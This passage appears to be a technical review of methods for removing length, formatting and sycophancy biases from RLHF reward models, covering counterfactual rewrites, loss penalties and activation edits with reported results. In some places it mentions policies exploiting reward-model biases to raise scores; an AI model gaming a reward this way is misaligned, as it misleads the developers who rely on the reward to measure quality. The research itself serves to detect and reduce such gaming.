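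Suppose each attribute adds 0.5 undeserved points, and each pair of attributes that occur together adds another 0.4. Suppose also that training on the three contrasts removes exactly 0.5 points per attribute.

| Attributes present | Number of combinations | Undeserved points before | Undeserved points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| All three | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

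The retrained model would pass a test on each attribute separately but still give 1.2 undeserved points to a response that was long, technical and vague. A neural network could generalise better or worse than this, but one could not tell which from the three contrasts. Making all eight combinations score equally requires at least seven contrasts, such as one between the plain response and each of the others. Five attributes require at least 31.

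Rewrites that change one attribute at a time can still teach the model how attributes interact if the original responses vary. For example, lengthening a response that is already technical shows the model what length adds when jargon is present. Each of the three attributes can be changed under four combinations of the other two, which gives twelve contrasts. If the 1,500 examples in the joint experiment were spread evenly, each contrast would get 125. With five attributes, there would be 80 contrasts with about 19 examples each.

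Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded only responses that already had the target attribute, so some of their source responses probably had one of the other attributes. They did not balance the source responses by the other attributes they had, so combinations that were rare in the Skywork data would have remained rare in the new examples. A developer could instead choose source responses with each combination of the other attributes, or add two attributes at once.

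### When a rewrite changes another attribute

The rewrites may change more than the intended attribute. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a ten-word answer about exercise, but the longer version also adds jargon, mentioning "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels. Their example of jargon also lengthens the answer, from 9 words to 15. To add vagueness, they prompt for a wider range of related topics, which may add length or turn prose into a list.

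Rewrites that change an unintended attribute can undermine a joint correction. If the long rewrites also contain jargon, the reward model can learn to reject them by penalising jargon alone, and long plain answers will keep their undeserved bonus. If the pairs are labelled as ties, a bonus of 0.5 for length and a penalty of 0.5 for jargon would fit perfectly, since the two cancel whenever they occur together. A developer can measure every attribute in both versions and discard pairs in which the wrong one changed, but discarding too many would leave only the responses that are easiest to rewrite.

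Rewriting a response can also change its quality. Turning prose into a list may remove the reasoning that connected its points, and adding a hedge may make an overconfident claim accurate. If the original and the rewrite are labeled a tie in such cases, the reward model learns to ignore a real difference in quality.

### Separating length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses two kinds of rewrite to address the overlap between length and quality. One changes a response's length but keeps its meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. The other makes the content worse but keeps the length roughly the same. A classifier checks whether the meaning changed as intended.

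The researchers used the first kind to find choices that depended on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. They shorten A to about B's length, producing A′, and check whether the model now prefers B. They repeated the test with several rewrites of each response and counted a pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed the original choice. This happened in 47.4% of 49,861 pairs, all from examples whose preferred response was clearly longer.

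For each biased pair, the reward model was trained to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a version of A with similar length but worse content. The second type of example is meant to stop the model from learning that short answers are always better.

The labels are a weakness when biases overlap. Kim and colleagues replaced the original labels with a reference model's choices. If that model prefers B once the lengths match, the reason could be B's content or its bold type or confident tone. If the reason is type or tone, training on the new label would strengthen another bias while correcting the length bias. The researchers did not measure other stylistic attributes, and they note that the method assumes a clean separation between length and content.

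Retraining raised the model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, which suggests that much of the length bias had gone. But the model was still not good at recognising quality. Random guessing would score 50%, and the model's RewardBench average was also close to chance, at 50.6% compared with 48.6% before. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

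Even so, a policy trained with PPO on the new scores did better than one trained on the original scores. Its length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%, and its ordinary win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.5%. The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain an improvement of this size, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a stronger reward model.

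### Pairing responses across prompts

The methods so far work on attributes that someone has chosen. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced robust reward model training, which needs neither a list of biases nor any rewriting. It varies the prompt by pairing responses with prompts they weren't written for.

Each training example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The method draws two other examples at random and takes their four responses, which are unrelated to the prompt. It pairs each of the two original responses with each unrelated one, giving eight new pairs in which the original response is always preferred. It also labels the six possible pairs of unrelated responses as ties.

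In the first eight pairs, a plain response that annotators rejected can beat a long, formatted one they chose for another prompt. Winners and losers have the same mix of lengths and formats on average. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, adding eight balanced pairs for each original lowers that share to about 51%. Training on the ties teaches the model to ignore any combination of style attributes when both answers are irrelevant. The ties include combinations that nobody would have thought to list, though rare combinations are still rare among them.

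Many of these pairs are too easy to teach the model much, because it can identify the on-topic response without using style. Liu and colleagues therefore scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The resulting training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the original 700,000.

The average RewardBench score rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on Chat Hard improved by 14 points, but accuracy on Reasoning fell by 4. The results for policies were stronger. After DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, and answers were 29% shorter. Best-of-64 selection improved similarly, from 40.5% to 62.8%. The ties contributed little, since leaving them out gave a DPO policy with a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% and a slightly higher MT-Bench score.

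To test an attribute other than length, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, and then to some of the best-of-N candidates. RRM selected candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers did not measure formatting or tone separately, so the evidence that RRM handles several biases together is mostly indirect.

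RRM also cannot isolate biases that depend on the prompt. A response that agrees with a user's opinion about modern art is no longer sycophantic when it is paired with a question about cooking. Moving responses between prompts therefore removes the sycophancy that the reward model needs to learn to ignore. It may also fail to teach the model to ignore style when comparing relevant answers, where the choice is harder.

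### Changing quality instead of style

CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) rewrites answers to change the attributes that should affect their score. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) have a language model list the attributes that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then makes a good answer worse, or a bad answer better, in one of those attributes while trying to hold the others fixed. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

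In one example, a user asks about causes of global warming. The more accurate version of the answer is longer and the more concise version is shorter, but both are preferred to the original, so length alone cannot predict the label across the two pairs. When side effects don't balance like this, CROME places both answers from a pair under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If clearer answers are usually longer, these ties discourage the reward model from rewarding length itself.

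The 2025 version by Srivastava and colleagues includes a direct comparison with RRM, using reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. The pairwise models process both responses together, while the Bradley-Terry models score each one separately.

| RewardBench average | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

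CROME's largest advantage was on Safety, where it beat RRM by 12.4 points with the pairwise model and 10.9 with the Bradley-Terry model. On Chat Hard, CROME's Bradley-Terry version was 3.3 points worse than RRM. Because CROME trains directly on examples of quality, its higher accuracy could come from learning more about quality as well as from losing biases.

A better test of bias is reWordBench, which paraphrases RewardBench's text or adds irrelevant material without changing which response is better. The pairwise CROME model was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 such changes. Its accuracy still fell 19.8% from the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its advantage was already present before the changes. The tied pairs did help, since every version of CROME that included some form of them did better on both benchmarks than the version without any.

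Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, this kind of training can recover the true reward even when that reward depends on interactions between pairs of quality attributes. The number of examples needed grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes perfect rewrites that change one quality attribute and leave style alone. CROME's own examples break that assumption. In the one about global warming, the more accurate answer is also longer.

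## Training objectives that remove bias information

A developer can also leave the preference data as it is and change the training loss. One part of the loss still trains the reward model to predict which response annotators chose, and another penalises the model when its scores or internal representation reveal an attribute such as length. The developer doesn't have to write counterfactual responses or correct the scores after training, but usually has to measure the attribute on every training response.

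### From a length head to a length curve

An early method of this kind is *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Its reward model has two linear heads that read the same hidden representation, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their outputs has to predict the annotators' choices, and the loss has an extra term:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

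Minimising this term pushes length information into the length head and out of the quality head. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score. At similar response lengths, the resulting policies had higher win scores than policies trained with a fixed length penalty.

A single length head handles overlapping biases poorly. In the earlier worked example, the reward is quality + 0.5L + 0.5F, and length and formatting have a correlation of 0.6. ODIN's loss then favours a length head of 0.8L and a quality head of quality − 0.3L + 0.5F, because that quality score is uncorrelated with length. Fitting a line to length alone produced the same overcorrection.

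Adding a formatting head would solve this example, but the approach becomes awkward with more heads. *ODIN* covers only the case in which every head except one is matched to a measured attribute. When an effect depends on two attributes together, neither attribute's head captures it. The interaction term from the earlier example, 0.4LF, has no correlation with L or F, so the penalties leave it in the quality score.

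Ordinary correlation measures only linear relationships, so it can miss a curved relationship between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses this with FiMi-RM, which first trains an ordinary reward model. A small network then takes only the length of each response as input and learns to output a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. The reward model then trains on the preference loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's output. The two networks alternate, training for eight steps each. If the small network can fit any curve, a correlation of zero means that the average score is the same at every length.

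The learned curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators, depending on which response was longer.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5 7B, rejected longer | Gemma 2 9B, chosen longer | Gemma 2 9B, rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
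| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM reduced the gap from 24 points to 8 with Qwen and from 33 to 3 with Gemma, while overall accuracy changed by less than a point. After DPO, the Qwen policy's length-controlled win rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% when using the ordinary reward model, and its answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. The gain for Gemma was smaller, from 57.4% to 59.5%.

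The published method handles only length. To extend it, a developer could give the small network several attributes, so that it learns the bias as a function of all of them, including interactions. Training would then have to keep alternating between the two networks. For example, if the small network has learned that the bias follows L + F, the reward model can bring its correlation with L + F to zero by changing its bias from 0.5L + 0.5F to 0.5L − 0.5F. The penalty has no effect on this new pattern until the small network learns it. The developer would also need reliable measurements of attributes such as tone and agreement, and enough training responses with each combination of attributes.

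### Penalising mutual information

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures dependence of any form:

I(a; b) = E[log (p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))]

It is zero only when a and b are independent. Their method, called DIR, aims to maximise

I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; bias attribute).

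Neither term can be computed exactly, so the researchers use bounds. For the first term, a lower bound by Barber and Agakov equals the negative of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant, so ordinary training already increases this bound.

For the second term, they use the fact that the reward model computes its scores from the hidden representation, so its predictions cannot contain more information about length than that representation does. They then apply an upper bound called CLUB, which relies on a classifier q that predicts the attribute b from the representation h:

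penalty = average log q(b | h) for matching h and b − average log q(b | h) for shuffled h and b

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Record whether the chosen response in each pair is longer than the rejected one.
2. Subtract the rejected response's hidden representation from the chosen one's.
3. Train a small two-layer classifier to predict the answer to step 1 from this difference.
4. Use the classifier to compute the penalty.
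5. Update the reward model to reduce the preference loss plus λ times the penalty.

Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 90%. The average log-probability is −0.11 for the matching labels and −1.20 for the shuffled ones, so the penalty is about 1.10. If the representation reveals nothing about length, the classifier can only answer 50% each time, and the penalty is zero. (In the paper's printed loss, the penalty has the opposite sign, which would encourage the model to keep the information. The accompanying explanation makes the intended direction clear.)

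A penalty near zero can also mean that the classifier is too weak to find information that is still there. Training a new, larger classifier on the finished reward model would be a good check. In the researchers' comparison, training with this method took only about a third longer than usual.

In principle, mutual information can detect the interaction 0.4LF. But Li and colleagues found exact lengths too hard to predict from the representation, so their classifier predicts only which response is longer. This loses part of mutual information's advantage. Reversing the signs of L and F in both responses of a pair turns long into short and formatted into plain. Each response's LF stays the same, but the other response is now the longer one. If L and F follow a normal distribution, both versions of the pair are equally common, so the LF term alone doesn't help predict which response is longer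 or more formatted. A separate yes-or-no penalty for each attribute could therefore miss this interaction entirely.

### Length, sycophancy and format in separate runs

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and format in separate runs, with a different training set for each.

The length experiment used a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the Skywork preference data. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR. The DIR value was the lowest of the methods compared but is still high. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences between prompts rather than bias.

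The policy results were better. After PPO with DIR, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% when trained with a public Skywork reward model and 62.8% before training. About three-quarters of the rise from 62.8% came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. A gain that large may come more from changes in how the policy phrased its answers than from added knowledge. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 19.7% with DIR and 13.2% with the Skywork reward model.

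To test sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some of the responses in a preference dataset. In one setting, 40% of the examples contained the phrase, and in 70% of those, it was in the chosen response. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase. Accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training and 88.6% with DIR.

DIR did not completely remove the model's reliance on the phrase. In another setting, where the phrase was usually in the rejected response during training, the DIR model was right on 87.4% of unmodified test pairs but on 93.9% of pairs in which the rejected response contained the phrase. A model unaffected by the phrase would have done equally well on both. A fixed phrase is also much easier to detect than ordinary sycophancy, such as excusing a user's conduct.

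For format, they followed the recipe from *From Lists to Emojis*, described earlier, and added a small number of pairs in which the response with bold type or a list was always preferred. The ordinary reward model preferred the bold version in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version in 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. Accuracy fell by about 5 points in one section of RewardBench and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three.

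### Two penalties at once

The paper's only joint experiment covered length and the sycophantic phrase, but not format. Each attribute had its own classifier and penalty, with λ = 1 for both. The single-penalty rows in the table show results from the length-only model for the two length measures and from the phrase-only model for the phrase measure.

| Examples with the phrase | Training | Correlation of score and length | Accuracy when the rejected response has the phrase | RM-Bench hard split |
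|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 0.481 | 82.6% | 39.9% |
| 40% | Single penalty | 0.424 | 88.6% | 44.3% |
| 40% | Both penalties | 0.445 | 84.4% | 46.9% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 0.467 | 79.7% | 37.6% |
| 80% | Single penalty | 0.408 | 86.2% | 44.8% |
| 80% | Both penalties | 0.424 | 85.1% | 45.2% |

Joint training improved on ordinary training in every column and did best on RM-Bench's hard split. But each correction was weaker than when used alone. Joint training achieved 63 to 74% of the length penalty's reduction in length correlation and 30 to 83% of the phrase penalty's improvement in accuracy. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off. That may be right, although the wide range suggests that repeated runs could give quite different numbers.

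The experiment also provides little evidence about overlapping biases. The researchers placed the phrase regardless of response length, and it adds only four words, so the two attributes were almost unrelated in the training data. The result shows that two penalties can work together when the attributes are nearly independent, but in real responses agreement and length are related. The paper reports no policy trained with the joint reward model, so there is no evidence on whether a policy would have exploited formatting or some other attribute instead.

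### Separating the causes of a text

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when bias can in principle be separated from quality. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response. They call the variables that depend on a measured attribute S, such as length, spurious. A reward model should use only the other variables, which are independent of S.

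Their first theorem says that the non-spurious variables are identifiable as a group. This means that a learned representation can contain exactly the same information as those variables, though it may encode it differently. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The hidden variables and the text determine each other exactly.
- S affects the spurious variables strongly enough that any event involving them has a different probability under at least two values of S.

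The second theorem requires several annotators but no measured attribute. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and the annotators must differ enough. The variables that all of them use are then identifiable. These are the non-spurious variables only if every annotator uses all the non-spurious variables and no spurious variable influences every annotator. The last condition is a serious limitation for reward models, because people seem to share the models' preference for lists. If all annotators like lists, the method will treat lists as part of quality.

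In practice, Ng and colleagues use only the version with a measured attribute. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from it. A penalty makes one part of the list independent of S, and a small reward model takes only that part as input.

On synthetic data, the learned and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers also tested two biases in real text, again separately. One was the phrase "Yes, you are right," and the other came from shoe reviews in which positive examples mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied how well each cue predicted the right answer at test time and recorded the lowest accuracy.

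| Reward model | Sycophantic phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier invariance method | 54% | 34% |
| Non-spurious variables only | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The improvement is large, but 60% is not far above chance. These reward models used BERT, a small and old language model, so reward models built on a larger, newer one might do much better. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the variables. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that read the whole compressed list, including the spurious part, reached 55%, so compression alone accounts for most of the rise from 31% to 60%. Dropping the spurious part had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

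With several attributes, S would become a list, and the reward model could use only variables independent of all the attributes on it. Each new attribute might therefore remove more of the information the reward model needs.

### Adding quality scores instead

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to make reward models more robust by adding information. Their method, SMORM, trains one head on pairwise preferences and a second head to predict separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The heads share a representation, and the loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the squared error of the attribute scores. They hope that learning finer distinctions will improve the representation that the preference head uses.

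The preference head became more accurate. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, its RewardBench average rose from 68.2% to 72.8% with one pair of datasets and from 64.2% to 71.0% with another. With the first pair, accuracy on Chat Hard, where the shorter response is usually right, rose from 38.0% to 45.5%. This may mean that the model relied less on length, but its accuracy on Chat Hard is still below chance.

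The researchers also trained policies with PPO on prompts unlike the reward model's training data, and scored the answers with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score rose steadily with SMORM but fell with ODIN. They take this as evidence that correcting length alone is not enough. However, the gold model had also learned from pairwise preferences. If it shares the tested reward model's biases, a policy can raise both scores by exploiting the same attribute.

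None of these results shows directly that SMORM reduces reliance on surface attributes. The main RM-Bench results are for the attribute head and combine the easy and hard splits. Comparing the preference head's accuracy on the two splits, with and without the attribute scores, would be more informative. SMORM may also do little to reduce reliance on length, because predicting verbosity requires the shared representation to contain information about verbosity, and nothing in the loss prevents the preference head from using it. One version of SMORM uses the plain average of the attribute scores as the reward. If a higher verbosity score means a wordier answer, that version explicitly rewards length.

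### What removing the information costs

Removing all information about length from a reward model's score also removes any information about quality that is correlated with length. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and a reward model measures quality perfectly. If both follow a normal distribution, subtracting the part of quality that length predicts makes the score independent of length, but the score then ranks about 90% of pairs correctly instead of all of them. If formatting also has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, removing both attributes reduces accuracy to 86% when they are uncorrelated with each other, and to 89% when their correlation is 0.6. Removing formatting as well reduces accuracy less when the two attributes overlap, because removing length has already removed much of the information about quality that formatting carries.

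Removal can still be worthwhile if the bias is large enough. In the same example, a reward of quality + 0.5L ranks about 87.5% of pairs correctly, so removing all length information improves its accuracy. If the bias is smaller than about 0.37L, keeping it gives better rankings. These figures are for random pairs, before any policy exploits the bias.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what has to be independent of length. Suppose each pair has one correct response, which is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A perfect reward model would prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. To remove all information about length from its choices, it would have to prefer the longer response in only half of them, and so get at least 10% of the pairs wrong. DIR's stated objective would push the model towards that 50% rate.

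DIR's actual penalty is milder, because its classifier always receives the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. If the representation contained only correctness, this difference would be the same in every pair and would not reveal which response was longer. The penalty therefore pushes the model to do equally well whether the chosen response is longer or shorter, which a perfect model can achieve in this example. It works less well when annotators favour length. A short response then has to be clearly better to win, so even a score based purely on quality separates the two responses by a wider margin when the chosen one is shorter, and the penalty would discourage that unbiased score.

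When Li and colleagues raised the penalty's strength, λ, from 1 to 10, the gap between RM-Bench's easy and hard splits fell from more than 40 points to about 10, and the overall score rose slightly. But accuracy on the normal split, where the two responses have the same style, fell from 73.6% to 71.3%. Losing a style shortcut should not matter there, so the stronger penalty probably removed some useful information as well. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped sharply. The researchers used λ = 1 for their main experiments, which protects accuracy but leaves most of the dependence on style in place.

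A developer could limit this drawback by applying the penalty only among responses of similar quality, such as correct answers to the same mathematics problem. The reward model could then still score longer answers higher when their content is better. This would require quality labels that are free of the bias.

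## Suppressing bias signals in the model's activations

A developer can also suppress a bias in a finished reward model without changing its weights, by altering some of its activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) while it scores a response. The developer must first locate the bias, which researchers have looked for as a direction in the final hidden representation, as a set of individual neurons, and as features that a second network extracts.

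### Finding and removing a direction

A linear probe reads an attribute from an activation h by measuring how far h extends in some direction p, which is the number p·h. Fein and colleagues find p by comparing averages:

p = average h of responses with the attribute − average h of responses without it, rescaled to length 1

Here h is the representation at the last token, which the reward head turns into the score. For length, they compared verbose and concise correct answers to the same math problems. For uncertainty, they compared each answer with a copy that began with a hedge. To build the probes, they set aside 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and 1,172 from a fourth. None of this required people to judge which response was better.

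Removing the direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. If the reward head is linear with weights w, the score changes to

r′(x) = r(x) − α(p·h)(w·p).

The correction therefore depends on each response's representation, so two hedged answers can receive different corrections, which subtracting a fixed b(c(x)) does not allow. The method is equivalent to editing the scoring layer, because leaving h unchanged and replacing w with w − α(w·p)p gives the same scores.

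When directions overlap, subtracting each one separately removes their shared component more than once. In the earlier example, a unit of length shifted h by u, and a unit of formatting shifted it by 0.6u + 0.8v. Subtracting the two parts separately would make an extra unit of formatting lower the score by 0.3. Fein and colleagues avoid this with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which replaces each new probe with the part of it that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the example, neither attribute then affects the score. The order of the probes makes no difference, unlike the order in which a developer fits and subtracts curves.

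### Length, uncertainty and position

The table compares the five reward models before and after each removal. The length gap is accuracy when the correct answer is verbose minus accuracy when it is concise. The hedging loss is the drop in accuracy when the correct answer hedges. Both are in percentage points and should be close to zero.

| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging loss before | Hedging loss after |
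|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Three of the newer models closed about three-quarters of the length gap by picking the verbose correct answer more often, while their accuracy on concise answers hardly changed. The improvement in Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's gap disappeared because its accuracy on verbose answers, which had depended almost entirely on length, fell from 84% to 47%.

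The uncertainty probe had the clearest success. Before the removal, the Skywork Llama model almost always scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one on MMLU, whether or not it could tell which answer was correct. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version in 65% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly and in 34% when it had not. The preference for confidence had masked a useful signal of the model's own reliability. The pattern was weaker on mathematics, and the Skywork Qwen3 8B model still preferred the plain version in 61% of cases it had ranked wrongly.

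A related test shows the risk of removing too much of the bias signal. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it had answered correctly. Full removal (α = 1) raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation unchanged and raised that of Ai2's model from 0.27 to 0.33. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero in every model.

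Position bias was harder to correct in the newer models. When the options were written in a sentence, DeBERTa's accuracy gap on mathematics between the first and last positions fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but the Skywork Llama model's fell only from 24.3 to 19.1.

### Using the probes on other tasks

The probes may not have the same effect outside the tasks used to build them. On RewardBench 2, the length probe reduced the correlation between response length and DeBERTa's scores from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for Ai2's model. In that model, the probe had removed a penalty on verbose mathematics answers, which raised the scores of long answers of every kind. Fein and colleagues regard the increase in correlation as the intended repair of an overcorrection. It could equally be a new length bias on tasks where the model had no penalty to remove, and the correlation alone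 is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

For best-of-64 selection on open-ended requests, they built new length probes from the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 prompts. They also tested best-of-64 on mathematics problems, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, while the four newer models averaged about 69.4% with and without the probe.

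Fein and colleagues used several probes together to remove the directions for length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than two points. They did not measure the individual biases again afterward, so it is unknown whether each correction worked as well in combination as it had alone.

In a separate joint removal without the confidence probe, the better response's average lead over the worse one fell from 10.7 to 5.5 points in the Skywork Qwen3 8B model. With a fixed KL penalty, this roughly halves the reward's influence on a policy, so a developer comparing policies would need to rescale the scores first.

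### Why sycophancy and model style count as resistant

Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases because removing one direction from the model's activations, or a few for position, corrects much of the bias. They classify sycophancy and the preference for a particular model's style as high-complexity.

The sycophancy probe was built from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. The table shows simple averages over the four benchmarks. The first pair of columns covers questions the reward model had answered correctly on its own, and the second pair covers those it had answered wrongly.

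| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion, before | After | Accepts a correct suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

Helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement in every model, which is the main reason for the label. Some of that loss is harmless, since a reward model unaffected by the user's opinion would score zero in all four columns. The more serious failure is that wrong suggestions kept much of their influence. In Ai2's model they remained almost as effective as before, and on mathematics their effect rose from 76% to 89%.

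Fein and colleagues support the classification with iterative nullspace projection, a procedure that *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) also describes. The procedure trains a linear classifier to tell two groups of activations apart, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains another. If one direction holds the whole signal, the first classifier does well and the second does no better than chance. They score each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5. For length, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in Ai2's model but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model, so in the Skywork model one direction did not hold the whole signal even for length.

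For sycophancy, the two groups were agreement with correct suggestions and agreement with wrong ones. The first classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77, so the two groups are barely linearly separable in the final representation. A probe that removes one kind of agreement will therefore tend to remove the other.

The evidence on style is less convincing. The first classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.85, and the second was close to chance in four of the five models. Position followed much the same pattern in the Skywork Llama model (0.64, then 0.52), yet it is listed as low-complexity. Fein and colleagues also argue that style depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content. This is plausible, but their classifier results don't establish it.

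A bias that is "resistant" to this method may respond better to other edits. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the scoring layer for several attributes at once and found less sycophancy in the policies they trained with it.

### Neurons that track five attributes

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* works on individual neurons throughout the network. Its method, CIRM, targets five attributes: length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt, the number of exclamation marks, and the number of bold markers. It has four steps:

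1. Run 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and record every neuron's activation after the last token.
2. For each attribute, rank the neurons by the correlation between their activation and the attribute, and select the k most positive and the k most negative.
3. Choose k for each attribute by searching over all five values together. With seven options per attribute there are 16,807 combinations, and an automatic search tried 100 of them.
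4. When scoring new responses, replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

The search chose very different settings for the two reward models. In GRM it selected about 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, mostly for length and paragraphs. In FsfairX it selected about 1,900, or 0.085%.

The method aims to estimate what causal analysis calls a controlled direct effect. Let m(x) be the activations of the selected neurons for response x. An ordinary reward model compares two responses by their total effect,

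r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)),

which includes everything that the neurons contribute. The controlled direct effect fixes the neurons at the same values m* for both responses:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

If the selected neurons carried all of the bias and nothing else, suppressing them would leave the score difference that the responses would have if their lengths and formats were equal. Choosing neurons by correlation doesn't guarantee either condition. A selected neuron can track length without affecting the score, or it can also carry information about content, and the unselected neurons may still carry most of the bias.

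In one of the paper's examples, FsfairX scores two explanations of why leaves change colour. The wrong one is longer, partly in bold, and refers to a made-up "autumn hormone". It scored 0.016 points above the correct one before the intervention and 0.063 below it afterwards. The ranking is now right, but a shift of less than 0.1 points can reverse only very close decisions.

### How much the biases fell

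Like the earlier table on length-only corrections, the next table gives RewardBench accuracy gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the reward model is more accurate when the better response has more of the attribute. Both tables omit bold type.

| Attribute | GRM before | GRM after | FsfairX before | FsfairX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.6 | +0.8 | +17.2 | +17.2 |
| Paragraphs | +2.1 | +4.1 | +17.6 | +18.8 |
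| Words shared with the prompt | +2.3 | +1.4 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| Exclamation marks | +8.8 | +8.8 | +19.7 | +19.3 |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of length pair, whereas length-only corrections usually gain on one kind and lose on the other. But the percentages imply that each gain came from one or two pairs out of roughly 900 to 1,200. FsfairX's length gap did not change.

The results on RM-Bench are similar. GRM's accuracy on the hard split rose from 45.68% to 47.59%, and its accuracy on the easy split fell by half a point. FsfairX's hard accuracy fell from 49.82% to 49.04% and its easy accuracy rose slightly, so it became a little more dependent on style. By comparison, local regression on length changed the hard scores by 21 and 30 points. CIRM avoids that method's large losses mainly because it changes so little.

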